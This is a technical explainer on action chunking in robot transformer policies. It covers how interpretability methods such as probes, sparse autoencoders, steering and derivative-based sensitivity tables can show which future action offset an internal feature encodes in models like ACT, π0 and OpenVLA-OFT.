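# Action chunking in robot transformers and which future timestep an internal feature encodes

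## How a robot policy predicts many actions at once

Action chunking is a robot learning technique in which a neural network receives one observation and outputs a block of consecutive future actions. The robot carries out all or part of that block before the network runs again. The network is the robot's policy, the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. An observation usually consists of images from a few cameras, the current joint angles and, in many recent systems, a written instruction. An action is a short list of numbers. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used fourteen numbers per action: target positions for six joints and a gripper on each of two arms.

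Most large robot policies are transformers, the kind of network also used in language models. Researchers have begun to search them for internal directions that correspond to something a person can name, such as a closing gripper. If a policy outputs one action at a time, such a direction can affect only the next command, but in a chunked policy it may concern the next movement, a movement a second away, or the whole planned motion. Anyone who wants to use the direction as a warning signal, or change it to correct the robot, needs to know which of these it concerns.

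### One action or fifty

Robot policies of this kind mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the observation and the command at every moment. Training then adjusts the network to reproduce the commands. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training raises the probability that the policy assigns to each recorded action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, call this single-step policy Markovian because its output depends only on the current observation.

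A chunked policy has a longer training target. From the same observation it learns to predict the next $H$ actions,

$$A_t = (a_{t|t},\ a_{t+1|t},\ \ldots,\ a_{t+H-1|t}).$$

We write $a_{t'|t}$ for the action for time $t'$ predicted from the observation at time $t$, following Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. The prediction horizon $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. An action's offset $h$ is its place in the chunk, counted from zero, so $a_{t+h|t}$ is the action for time $t+h$ predicted at time $t$. The robot carries out the first $s$ actions, where $s$ is at most $H$ and is called the execution horizon, and then queries the policy again with a fresh observation. *Rho* (2026), which describes a recent robot model, explains that $H$ is fixed in training but $s$ can be chosen at deployment. Zhao and colleagues instead write $k$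 for the prediction horizon, and Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, write $H_p$ and $H_e$ for the prediction and execution horizons.

The model in *π0* (2024), for example, predicts a chunk of 50 actions per query. On robots that take 50 commands a second (50 Hz), the chunk covers one second, and the robot executes 25 actions, or half a second's worth, before the next query.

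| Query at step | Steps the chunk covers | Steps the robot executes from it | Steps it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–49 | 0–24 | 25–49 |
| 25 | 25–74 | 25–49 | 50–74 |
| 50 | 50–99 | 50–74 | 75–99 |

Step 30 appears in two chunks. The query at step 0 produces $a_{30|0}$, at offset 30, and the query at step 25 produces $a_{30|25}$, at offset 5. The robot executes only $a_{30|25}$. No new image influences the commands between queries, so the action at step 24 is based on an image that is 0.48 seconds old.

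Discarding the end of each chunk is common. *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) compared discarded actions with the ones that replaced them in four policies and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. The two predictions for step 30, one at offset 30 and the other at offset 5, will therefore usually be very similar.

Offsets are measured in actions, and the time between actions varies by robot. π0 also controls some slower arms at 20 Hz, which execute 16 actions in 0.8 seconds. Offset 10 is 0.2 seconds ahead on the faster robots and 0.5 seconds ahead on the slower ones.

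### Why predict so far ahead

Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in its current form in 2023 as Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). Diffusion Policy, which another group published at about the same time, also predicts sequences of actions. The term "chunk" comes from psychology, where it means a group of movements that a person stores and performs as a unit.

The main motive for predicting many actions at once was to limit compounding errors. A cloned policy makes small mistakes, and each one leaves the robot in a position slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction worse. Over hundreds of steps, the robot drifts into situations it wasn't trained for. Episodes in the ACT experiments lasted 400 to 700 steps. A policy that executes 100 actions per query is queried only four to seven times per episode, so its mistakes have fewer chances to affect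 its later inputs.

Pauses in human demonstrations were another reason to predict several actions at once. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) points out that human operators hesitate and pause between movements, and that policies learn to copy the pauses. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a simulated task in which the robot must open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The demonstrator lowers the arm to the handle, stops for several steps, and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the robot can't determine from the present observation whether to wait or pull. A single-step policy learns to do each with some probability, whereas a chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull after it. On a held-out demonstration, the single-step policy's prediction error was close to that of a policy that can represent the pause, except around step 80, where the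 demonstrator paused and the single-step policy's error was noticeably higher.

ACT's success rate rose from 1% when it predicted single actions to 44% when it predicted chunks of 100, averaged over two simulated tasks, each with scripted and with human demonstrations.

Later work has confirmed the benefit but cast doubt on parts of the explanation. Lazzati and colleagues built a comparison policy that decides at every step, like a single-step policy, but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, this delayed policy succeeded 94.0% of the time, against 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for the single-step policy. Because the delayed policy makes as many decisions as the single-step policy, making fewer decisions cannot explain its advantage on those tasks. They also show that, with smooth, deterministic dynamics, a single-step policy's shortfall can grow like $2^T\epsilon$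 in a bad case, where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ is the size of the imitation error. Executing $k$ actions at a time keeps the shortfall within the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}\epsilon$, and a delay of $k$ steps gives the same bound. For $T=100$ and $k=10$, the two factors are roughly $10^{30}$ and $3\times10^{10}$. These worst cases are a poor guide to how a typical robot performs, but they indicate that the gain comes from using an older observation, which predates some of the accumulated drift.

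Delay does not fully explain chunking's advantage. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from another simulated benchmark, chunking reached 75.2% and the best delayed policy reached 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit ensembling. During training, a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations made at many different times before it, so it behaves somewhat like an ensemble of predictors. If they are right, one set of weights predicts the same moment at many lags, and there may be no single direction that represents "the next action".

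The role of stability is also disputed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially, and the key condition is that the controlled system is stable. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested that condition on twelve simulated tasks by adding a small error to one action and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The result was unclear in most states. Where it was clear, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan rarely turned growth into clear decay. Goyal concludes that compounding errors alone do not explain why chunking works.

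There is also a practical reason for chunking, which may matter most for large models. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one run of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A chunk covering half a second to two seconds lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next one.

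Chunking is now standard in VLAs. Lazzati and colleagues find it in nearly every large robot policy since ACT. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, uses chunks of 50 actions in all its VLAs, and *π*0.6* (2025) describes a later model in the family that still produces chunks at 50 Hz. *Being-M0.7* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots, with 30 commands per query and a new query every 0.6 seconds. The original OpenVLA, which several interpretability studies have examined, is an exception. It outputs a single action per query, so results about its features cannot show which future timestep a feature encodes. The horizon can also differ between versions of the same model. Xu and colleagues ran versions of π0.5 that predict 50 actions on one benchmark and 10 on another.

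### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a VLA, a token may represent a patch of an image, a word of the instruction, or part of the coming action. Each layer of the network updates every token's vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The vector a layer outputs for one token is called an activation. π0 generates its chunk in an action expert, a smaller transformer that attends to the vision-language model. The expert has 18 layers, its activations have 1,024 numbers each, and each of the 50 future actions has its own action token.

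A single coordinate of an activation vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. The network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, and call a direction that tracks one quantity a feature.

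A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions $u_i$ and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and almost all the strengths $\alpha_i(x)$ are zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Afterwards a person or an automatic rule inspects the moments at which a feature is on and gives it a name.

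To build a probe, the researcher first chooses a quantity, such as the gripper command, then trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict it from the policy's activations. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about that quantity. With a steering vector, the researcher changes the activations by adding a direction to them while the policy runs, then checks whether the robot behaves differently.

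Information can be decodable from a robot policy's activations and still have little effect on its behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes that identified the category of the written instruction from late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet on tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, removing the instruction lowered the success rate of one of their models, OpenVLA-OFT, only from 100% to 96%. On tasks where the scene left the goal open, removing it lowered the success rate from 98% to 12%. Whether decodable information affects behaviour can therefore depend on the situation, so a result from one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another.

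Most of these experiments run in simulation, on a few shared benchmarks. LIBERO has 130 tasks for a single arm, each with 50 human demonstrations. Studies of VLAs usually report results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling*, Mohsen, Elkaffash and colleagues (2026) describe these suites as varying the spatial layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks, including handing over a block and stacking blocks. In the ten that Xu and colleagues used, average episode length ranged from 128 to 622 frames. ALOHA is the two-armed, 50 Hz hardware that Zhao and colleagues built for under 20,000 dollars. They used it to test ACT on six physical tasks. They also tested ACT on two simulated tasks, passing a cube between grippers and inserting a peg in mid-air, which later studies use as a benchmark.

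### Three clocks

"Timestep" has several uses in this literature. Episode time $t$ counts control steps since the task began. The offset $h$ counts places within a chunk. Many policies add a denoising step, which counts repeated passes of the network inside a single query. π0, for example, generates its chunk by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that produce images. It starts from random noise of the same shape as the chunk and refines it $n$ times:

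$$A_t^{\tau+1/n} = A_t^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\,v(A_t^{\tau}, o_t, \tau).$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of how the noisy chunk should change, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). π0 uses ten passes, each of which updates all 50 actions together, so the fourth pass does not correspond to the fourth action. The ten passes take about 27 milliseconds in total on a desktop graphics card and produce one second of movement for a 50 Hz robot. *π0* writes robot time as a subscript and denoising time as a superscript. Mohsen and colleagues use the opposite convention for $\tau$, placing the noise at $\tau=1$ and counting down. ACT has no denoising time because it produces its chunk in one pass.

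An activation on one of π0's action tokens is thus identified by its layer, episode time, offset and denoising step. An activation on an image or word token has an episode time but no offset of its own. Analyses often start by averaging activations over the action tokens, which removes any differences between offsets before they can be examined.

### Four meanings of "this feature encodes offset h"

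A researcher who makes this claim may mean any of the following:

- The feature is active on the action token for offset $h$.
- A probe can decode the action $a_{t+h|t}$ from the feature.
- Changing the feature changes $a_{t+h|t}$.
- The feature marks a phase of the task, such as the grasp, and that phase happens to fall $h$ steps after the query.

Where a feature appears, what it predicts and what it influences are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. The architecture determines which action token corresponds to which offset, but in π0 all action tokens attend to one another, so the token for offset 10 can carry information about offset 30. Decoding results are easy to overinterpret because robot motion is smooth and a feature that predicts one action tends to predict its neighbours. Intervening on a feature can show that it influences the actions, but it may influence the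 whole chunk. A claim about offset $h$ in particular requires the action at $h$ to change more than the others.

Of the meanings a feature can have, existing methods are most likely to detect phase. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used the path of the robot's hand to locate events such as approach, contact and release, then ranked features by whether their activity spiked or switched around those events. Both the events and the windows around them are in episode time, so a high score ties a feature to a stage of the task but does not identify its offset. The names that Ahmed and colleagues assign to features have a similar limit. They distinguish "gripper near the bowl", a fact about the present, from "gripper closing next", a decision about the future, but "next" does not specify a number of steps. They show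 how the distinction can explain a failure in which the closing feature comes on while the nearness feature stays off, meaning that the policy has decided to close too early. They also treat a name as evidence only that the feature is on when the named fact holds, and steer the feature separately to test whether the policy uses it to act.

A hypothetical example shows how the four meanings can give different answers for the same feature. A robot with $H=50$ and $s=25$ is lowering its gripper towards a bowl, and the gripper is due to close at step 130 of the episode. The policy runs at step 100, so the closing is at offset 30. Suppose a feature is active on the action token for offset 10 during the final descent. The feature encodes offset 10 by location. It encodes offset 30 by decodability, because the closing reliably follows the descent in the demonstrations and a probe on the feature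 therefore predicts the gripper command at offset 30 very well. Suppressing the feature weakens the arm's downward motion at offsets 5 to 20 but does not change the gripper command, so the feature encodes offsets 5 to 20 by influence. It encodes the final descent by phase.

The next query, at step 125, helps to distinguish these readings. The closing is now at offset 5, and offset 30 refers to step 155, when the robot may be lifting the bowl. If the feature predicts whatever action is at offset 30, it should now predict the lift. If it predicts the closing, the probe should now succeed at offset 5 instead of 30.

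## Which parts of the network are tied to a timestep by design

A policy's design determines one of the four meanings in advance. If the network computes the action at offset 10 from one particular token, any activation on that token has offset 10 by location, whatever else it encodes. Policies differ a good deal in how far back into the network this link extends, and in π0-FAST no token corresponds to a single offset.

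### ACT

ACT has two encoders, one of which is used only in training. People perform the same movement in different ways, so Zhao and colleagues trained ACT as a conditional variational autoencoder, a model in which an extra vector $z$ accounts for variation that the observation can't explain. The training encoder computes $z$ from the current joint positions and the demonstrator's next actions. Its action tokens have fixed offsets, but $z$ summarises the whole chunk. After training, Zhao and colleagues discard this encoder and set $z$ to zero, so $z$ carries no information about the coming movement when the policy runs. Training without $z$ reduced average success on the two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2% with human demonstrations, but barely changed it with scripted ones.

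The second encoder processes the observation. An image network reduces each of four camera pictures to a grid of 15 by 20 patches, which gives 1,200 tokens. The joint positions and $z$ add one token each, for a total of 1,202, and each token has 512 numbers. The position code on an image token marks a place in the picture, not a time. Four layers of attention then mix the tokens. The input to the $z$ token never changes on the robot, but the token receives information about the scene from the others, so a feature on it describes the present observation rather than a style of movement. Every future action draws on all the tokens, so none of them has an offset.

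Offsets first appear in the decoder, which starts from 100 position vectors, one for each action in the chunk. Transformer papers call these vectors queries, a different use of the word from querying the policy. The decoder adds information from the encoder's output at each position, and a small network then turns the 512 numbers at position $h$ into the 14 numbers of $a_{t+h|t}$. The starting vectors are the same for every observation, so the one at position 10 identifies its position but contains no information about the scene. A probe could recover the offset from that vector perfectly without revealing anything about how the policy plans.

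Zhao and colleagues list seven decoder layers, but their released code computes actions from the first layer's output and leaves the rest unused, as Shridhar, Lo and James (2024) report in *Generative Image as Action Models*. Shridhar and colleagues used the last layer in their own version. The open-source library LeRobot reproduced the original behaviour by setting the number of decoder layers to one. Soare (2024) explains this choice in a code comment added in *Explain why n_encoder_layers=1 (#193)* (the title says "encoder", but the setting concerns the decoder).

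The bug makes the original ACT unusually easy to interpret. In a decoder layer, the 100 positions first exchange information, then each position reads from the encoder, and finally each position is transformed separately. In the released code, the vectors that the positions exchange all start at zero, and the position labels affect only how strongly one position attends to another. Every position therefore receives the same constant from the exchange in the first layer. Since no later layer contributes to the output, an activation at decoder position 10 can change only the action at offset 10. Any consistency between neighbouring actions must come from the shared encoder.

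This doesn't hold for versions that use more layers, because the positions have information to exchange from the second layer on. Anyone analysing an ACT model therefore needs to know which code produced it. In a model trained with the original code, a probe might well succeed on layers two to seven because they still receive informative input, but nothing in those layers affects the robot.

### OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT

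The original OpenVLA outputs its single action as seven tokens, one after another. Three stand for the hand's change in position, three for its change in rotation and one for the gripper. A token's place in the sequence determines which of these values it represents, and all seven belong to offset 0.

OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA that predicts eight actions at once, using 56 action tokens. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final layer gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers, and that a small network called the action head turns all 56 vectors into the chunk. The released OpenVLA-OFT code processes these vectors in groups of seven. It joins the vectors of tokens 0 to 6 into one vector of 28,672 numbers, from which the head computes the whole action at offset 0. Tokens 7 to 13 give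 the action at offset 1, and so on up to tokens 49 to 55, which give the action at offset 7. Token $j$ therefore belongs to offset $\lfloor j/7 \rfloor$ ($j/7$ rounded down).

The grouping ties each token to a timestep offset, but not to one of the seven numbers in the action. The head takes all seven vectors in a group as input together, so each vector can affect all seven numbers, and the last token is not necessarily "the gripper token". An analysis that treats it as one assumes a property of the original OpenVLA that the new head does not guarantee.

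The chunk is also short. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, six chunks lasted 2.4 seconds, so each covered 0.4 seconds, with successive actions 0.05 seconds apart. A feature of OpenVLA-OFT may still predict an event one second away, but no offset in the chunk corresponds to that event because it happens after the chunk ends.

### Flow-matching experts

Like π0, π0.5 has 50 action tokens, one per future action. Token $h$ takes in the noisy action at offset $h$ and returns an estimate of how that action should change, so the token's offset is fixed at both input and output. Grant and colleagues note that π0.5's action expert attends to the vision-language model's tokens at every layer.

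Because the model denoises the chunk in repeated passes, a final-layer activation is guaranteed to affect a single offset only in the last pass. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the final-layer activation of token 10 during one of ten passes. In that pass, only the estimate for action 10 changes. If it is the last pass, the chunk is finished and the other 49 actions stay the same. If it is the first, the altered action 10 becomes part of the input to the second pass, where the other tokens attend to it, and the change can spread over the remaining nine passes. Researchers who record activations without recording the pass cannot tell these cases apart.

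### π0-FAST

π0-FAST predicts its chunk as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model predicts words, but it first converts the chunk from a list of actions into a list of frequencies. The conversion is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. It describes a curve as a sum of fixed patterns, from a constant level through slow trends to rapid alternation, and records how much of each pattern the curve contains.

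A chunk of four commands for one joint illustrates the consequence. Each row of the table shows how the four commands change when one coefficient rises by 1.

| Coefficient | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ (level) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $c_1$ (slow trend) | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| $c_2$ | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| $c_3$ (fast alternation) | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

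For example, a joint that should turn steadily through 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees has coefficients of 6.00, −4.46, 0.00 and −0.32. Rounding them gives 6, −4, 0 and 0, and converting back gives 0.4, 1.9, 4.1 and 5.6 degrees. The compression thus describes four commands fairly well with two non-zero numbers.

Suppose an intervention changes $c_1$ from −4 to −5. The commands become −0.3, 1.6, 4.4 and 6.3 degrees, with the first two lower than before and the last two higher. No single token corresponds to offset 2, so raising that command by one degree without changing the others requires changing all four coefficients, by 0.50, −0.27, −0.50 and 0.65.

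The real tokenizer transforms each action dimension separately, rounds the coefficients, and lists the low-frequency coefficients of all dimensions before the high-frequency ones. It then merges frequent combinations of numbers into single tokens, using the same method that builds the vocabularies of language models. One token may therefore stand for several coefficients from several joints. The number of tokens also varies between chunks, so the fifth token may represent different frequencies in different chunks. Features on early tokens are more likely to concern the broad shape of the motion, and those on late tokens its finer detail, but a token's position doesn't tie a feature to a particular timestep.

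### AR-VLA

OpenVLA and π0-FAST are often called autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes an input for the next. Hu, Zaech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AR-VLA* that this is true only within a single query, because once the robot has acted, the model starts again from a new image. Their own model is autoregressive across the whole episode. It has one token per control step, and each token produces the action for the following step. A rolling memory keeps the activations of the last 20 steps, while a slower vision-language model replaces its description of the scene whenever it finishes processing a new image.

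Each action token in this design belongs to a specific step of the episode. At step 100, the memory still contains the token for step 90, which continues to influence the robot's actions even though that step has passed. An intervention can therefore affect later steps directly, because they attend to the altered activation until it leaves the memory. A chunked policy discards its activations at each new query, so an intervention there can persist only through its effect on the robot and the scene.

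AR-VLA also has to account for the age of the image. Hu and colleagues give image and instruction tokens the number of the step at which the camera took the picture. If the current step is $m$ and the picture dates from step $n$, the strength of attention depends on

$$q_m^{\top} R(m-n)\, k_n,$$

where $q_m$ is a vector from the current action token, $k_n$ a vector from the image token and $R$ a rotation that depends only on the difference in steps. An action at step 25 with an image from step 20 gets the same treatment as one at step 500 with an image from step 495. The rotation affects how much attention the image token receives but leaves its content unchanged, so the token itself still has no offset.

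The design depends on timing information. With it, the model succeeded in 61.5% of trials on four simulated tasks, compared with 29.2% without any position code and 3.1% with a static one. Both variants still had a lower prediction error on recorded demonstrations than the model with timing information. Hu and colleagues' versions of π0.5 and π0-FAST, built on the same vision-language model, reached 51.0% and 49.0%.

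They also made ACT's decoder autoregressive while keeping its size and overall structure. Success rose from 86.0% to 97.3% on cube transfer with scripted demonstrations, but fell from 20.0% to 6.7% on peg insertion with human demonstrations. Good control evidently doesn't require fixed slots for future actions, though they sometimes work better.

### Why the link weakens inside the network

In a network with one token per action, the output stage computes the action at offset $h$ from the final activation of token $h$ alone. One layer earlier, this is no longer true. Leaving out normalisation and the processing that each token undergoes separately, a layer with attention among action tokens computes

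$$x_h^{\ell+1} = x_h^{\ell} + \sum_j w_{hj}\, V x_j^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_h^{\ell}$ is the activation of token $h$ after layer $\ell$, $w_{hj}$ is token $h$'s attention weight on token $j$, and $V$ is a matrix of learned weights. Changing $x_{30}$ before this layer changes $x_{10}$ after it by an amount that depends on $w_{10,30}$. Over several layers, the change can also reach token 10 indirectly, for instance through token 20.

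The first term on the right carries each token's own vector forward, so a token often stays closely related to its own action, though the design does not guarantee this. Only measurement can show how strongly the tokens attend to one another, and even a large weight $w_{hj}$ has little effect if $V$ maps the relevant part of $x_j$ to almost nothing.

π0 and π0.5 use two-way attention, in which all action tokens attend to one another. SmolVLA, a smaller model with 50 action tokens, uses causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Mohsen and colleagues describe its expert as eight causal layers alternating with eight that attend to the vision-language model. Changing token 30 in SmolVLA therefore cannot affect the actions at offsets 0 to 29, in any layer or in any of the ten denoising passes.

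Even with causal attention, an early token can encode a late event. Token 0 has access to the image and the instruction. If these make it clear that the gripper will close at offset 30, the network can represent the closing on token 0 without information from token 30. Information about a later action on an early token is therefore not evidence of two-way attention.

Mohsen and colleagues found that the way tokens exchange information mainly affects the later actions. They replaced SmolVLA's causal attention layers with Mamba, which moves along the chunk and passes a running summary from each position to the next. When the robot executed only the first action of each chunk, the Mamba version scored 76.2% and the original 75.9%. When it executed all 50, Mamba scored 61.8% and the original 53.9%, a gap with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Since the action at offset 0 was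 no better, the gain must come from later in the chunk.

Two-way attention doesn't necessarily make all action tokens alike. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 usually fails when they replace its 50 action-token activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction based on their average, so the policy depends on information in the differences between positions.

### Image and instruction tokens

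Image and instruction tokens have no offset, since the network uses the same ones for every action in the chunk. Hu and colleagues call them "inherently atemporal". They may still influence some actions more than others. For example, a patch showing a bowl could matter little for the first few actions and a great deal for the grasp at offset 30, but this would have to be measured.

An input image can contain information about a future timestep if another model adds it. Shridhar and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator to paint coloured spheres on the camera images, marking where the robot's joints should be 20 steps later. A version of ACT then converts the painted images into 20 joint commands. At 20 observations a second, a patch showing a sphere contains information about where the robot should be one second later. This offset depends on what the patch shows, so the same token would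 have no offset if its patch showed only background.

### A sensitivity table

A derivative can measure how far a token's influence extends beyond its own offset. For token $i$ and offset $h$, let

$$S_{ih} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial a_{t+h|t}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert .$$

This is the size of the change in the action at offset $h$ per unit of a very small change in the activation of token $i$. The entries form a table with one row per token and one column per offset. To study a feature with direction $u$, the researcher multiplies the derivative by $u$ before taking its size. The entry then measures how much the action changes when the feature becomes slightly stronger on that token.

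Consider an invented policy with three action tokens, three offsets and actions that consist of one number. Feature A is localised:

| Feature A added at | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Token 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Feature B is spread out:

| Feature B added at | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
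| Token 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Strengthening feature A on token 1 mostly changes the action at offset 1, which receives 80% of the total effect. Strengthening feature B on token 1 changes the whole chunk, and offset 1 receives only 40% of the total effect. Both features might be active only on token 1, and their location would then suggest the same offset for both.

Many steering experiments broadcast a vector, adding it at every token position. If all the effects in the example are positive, the effect of broadcasting on each action is the sum of a column. Every column sums to 1.0 for both features, so broadcasting would make them look identical even though their tables clearly differ.

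Changing feature A at token 0 affects offset 0, and changing it at token 2 affects offset 2, so it encodes something like "the action at this position". A feature specific to offset 1 would have large values down the middle column, whichever token the researcher changed.

For some activations, the design forces table entries to be zero. In the summary below, "any" means only that the design permits an influence, which may be negligible.

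| Policy | Location of the activation | Offsets it can influence in the current chunk |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, original code | Decoder position $i$, first layer | $i$ only |
| ACT with several working decoder layers | Decoder position $i$, before the last layer | Any |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Action token $j$, final layer | $\lfloor j/7 \rfloor$ only |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Action token $j$, earlier layers | Any |
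| π0.5 | Action token $i$, final layer of the last pass | $i$ only |
| π0.5 | Action token $i$, earlier layers or passes | Any |
| SmolVLA | Action token $i$, earlier layers or passes | $i$ and later |
| π0-FAST | Any action token | Any |
| All of these | Image or instruction token | Any |

A derivative describes very small changes around one observation, so a steering vector large enough to alter the robot's behaviour may have effects that the derivative does not predict. The table also depends on the layer and the denoising pass. An expert with 18 layers, ten passes and 50 actions has 180 tables of 2,500 entries for each observation, so a researcher would have to choose a few layers and average over many observations. With π0-FAST and the original OpenVLA, a small change in an activation usually leaves the chosen token unchanged but occasionally switches it. The derivative does not capture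 those switches, so the researcher has to make a larger change and compare the decoded actions.

Derivatives of this kind are practical on large models. Jeong and colleagues differentiated through the action head of OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, to measure how its chunk responds to changes in the representation. They used a summary of the whole chunk, so their result doesn't give a separate value for each offset, but differentiating through the same head could give those values.

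### Tools from language models

Most methods for interpreting robot policies come from work on language models, where many of these complications don't arise. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that these methods rely on seven conveniences of one particular architecture. They include a single residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to), a single unembedding matrix (which converts the final activation into a score for every word), layers that are all alike, one pass of the network per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. The guide sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven architecture types and says that a VLA lacks between two and six of these conveniences, depending on its design. The methods still return plausible numbers, but according to the guide these "no longer mean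 what they did on an LLM". Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, likewise attribute part of the difficulty to VLAs' mixed inputs and outputs and to the fact that they often combine transformers with diffusion heads.

The logit lens, a common tool for language models, could mislead someone studying offsets in this way. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's activations to show which word scores highest at that point. The nearest equivalent in π0.5 would apply the expert's output stage to a middle-layer activation on token 10. The result would have the right number of components for an action, but it would be an estimate of how to change a noisy action in one denoising pass. Later layers could also still bring in information from the other 49 tokens. In an ACT model trained with the original code,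 the same procedure would produce 14 joint targets per position even from the fifth decoder layer, although that layer has no effect on the robot.

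## Probing experiments that try to read future moments from hidden activations

Probes measure how well an activation predicts the robot's future, unlike sensitivity tables, which list the actions that the activation can change. To study timing, researchers train a separate probe for each moment they want to predict.

### One probe for each offset

Suppose a researcher has run a policy on many recorded observations and saved the activation $x_i$ of action token $i$ each time. The probe for offset $h$ is

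$$\hat a_{t+h} = W_{ih}\,x_i + b_{ih},$$

where training chooses the weights $W_{ih}$ and the constant $b_{ih}$ so that the estimate comes as close as possible to the real action. Researchers often use ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Grant and colleagues used it with a separate probe for each dimension of the action, then removed the probe's direction from the activations to test whether the policy depended on it.

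The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a_{t+h} - \hat a_{t+h})^2}{\sum (a_{t+h} - \bar a)^2},$$

computed on data that the probe has not seen, with $\bar a$ as the average action. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Fitting a probe for each token-offset pair gives a table of scores with one row per token and one column per offset. For π0.5, that means 2,500 probes at a single layer and denoising pass. If each token contains information only about its own action, the high scores lie along the diagonal. If all the rows are alike, every token contains the same information about the chunk, so a token's position doesn't indicate what it encodes. If the scores in every row start high and fall at later offsets, the tokens mainly describe the present.

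Averaging the activations over tokens reduces this table to a single row, which still lets us compare near and far offsets. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead average the labels over a chunk, which merges the columns.

What a probe shows also depends on its target. In ACT, a probe that predicts the planned action $a_{t+h|t}$ from decoder position $h$ only reproduces what the output stage already does. Predicting the action that the robot eventually takes is harder, because the robot may replan before then. Predicting where an object will be is a different test, since most policies never output object positions. Most of the experiments below predict images or object positions rather than actions.

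### Why a feature for the present also predicts the future

Because robot motion is smooth, a researcher could mistake a feature that contains only the present action for a plan.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let each action, measured from its average, be a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the one before plus fresh random noise:

$$a_{t+1} = \rho\,a_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Applying this rule $k$ times gives $a_{t+k} = \rho^k a_t$ plus noise that is unrelated to $a_t$. If the variance of the actions stays constant, the correlation between actions $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, and the best prediction from the present action alone has $R^2 = \rho^{2k}$. With a correlation of 0.95 between successive actions, the scores are:

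| Steps ahead | Correlation with the present action | $R^2$ from the present action alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A probe could reach an $R^2$ of 0.60 five steps ahead and 0.36 ten steps ahead even if the feature it reads contains no information about the plan.

The same effect blurs the full table. If token 20 contained the exact action at offset 20 and nothing else, a probe on it would still score 0.60 at offsets 15 and 25, and above 0.5 at all 13 offsets from 14 to 26. Even a perfectly localised network would therefore produce a wide band around the diagonal.

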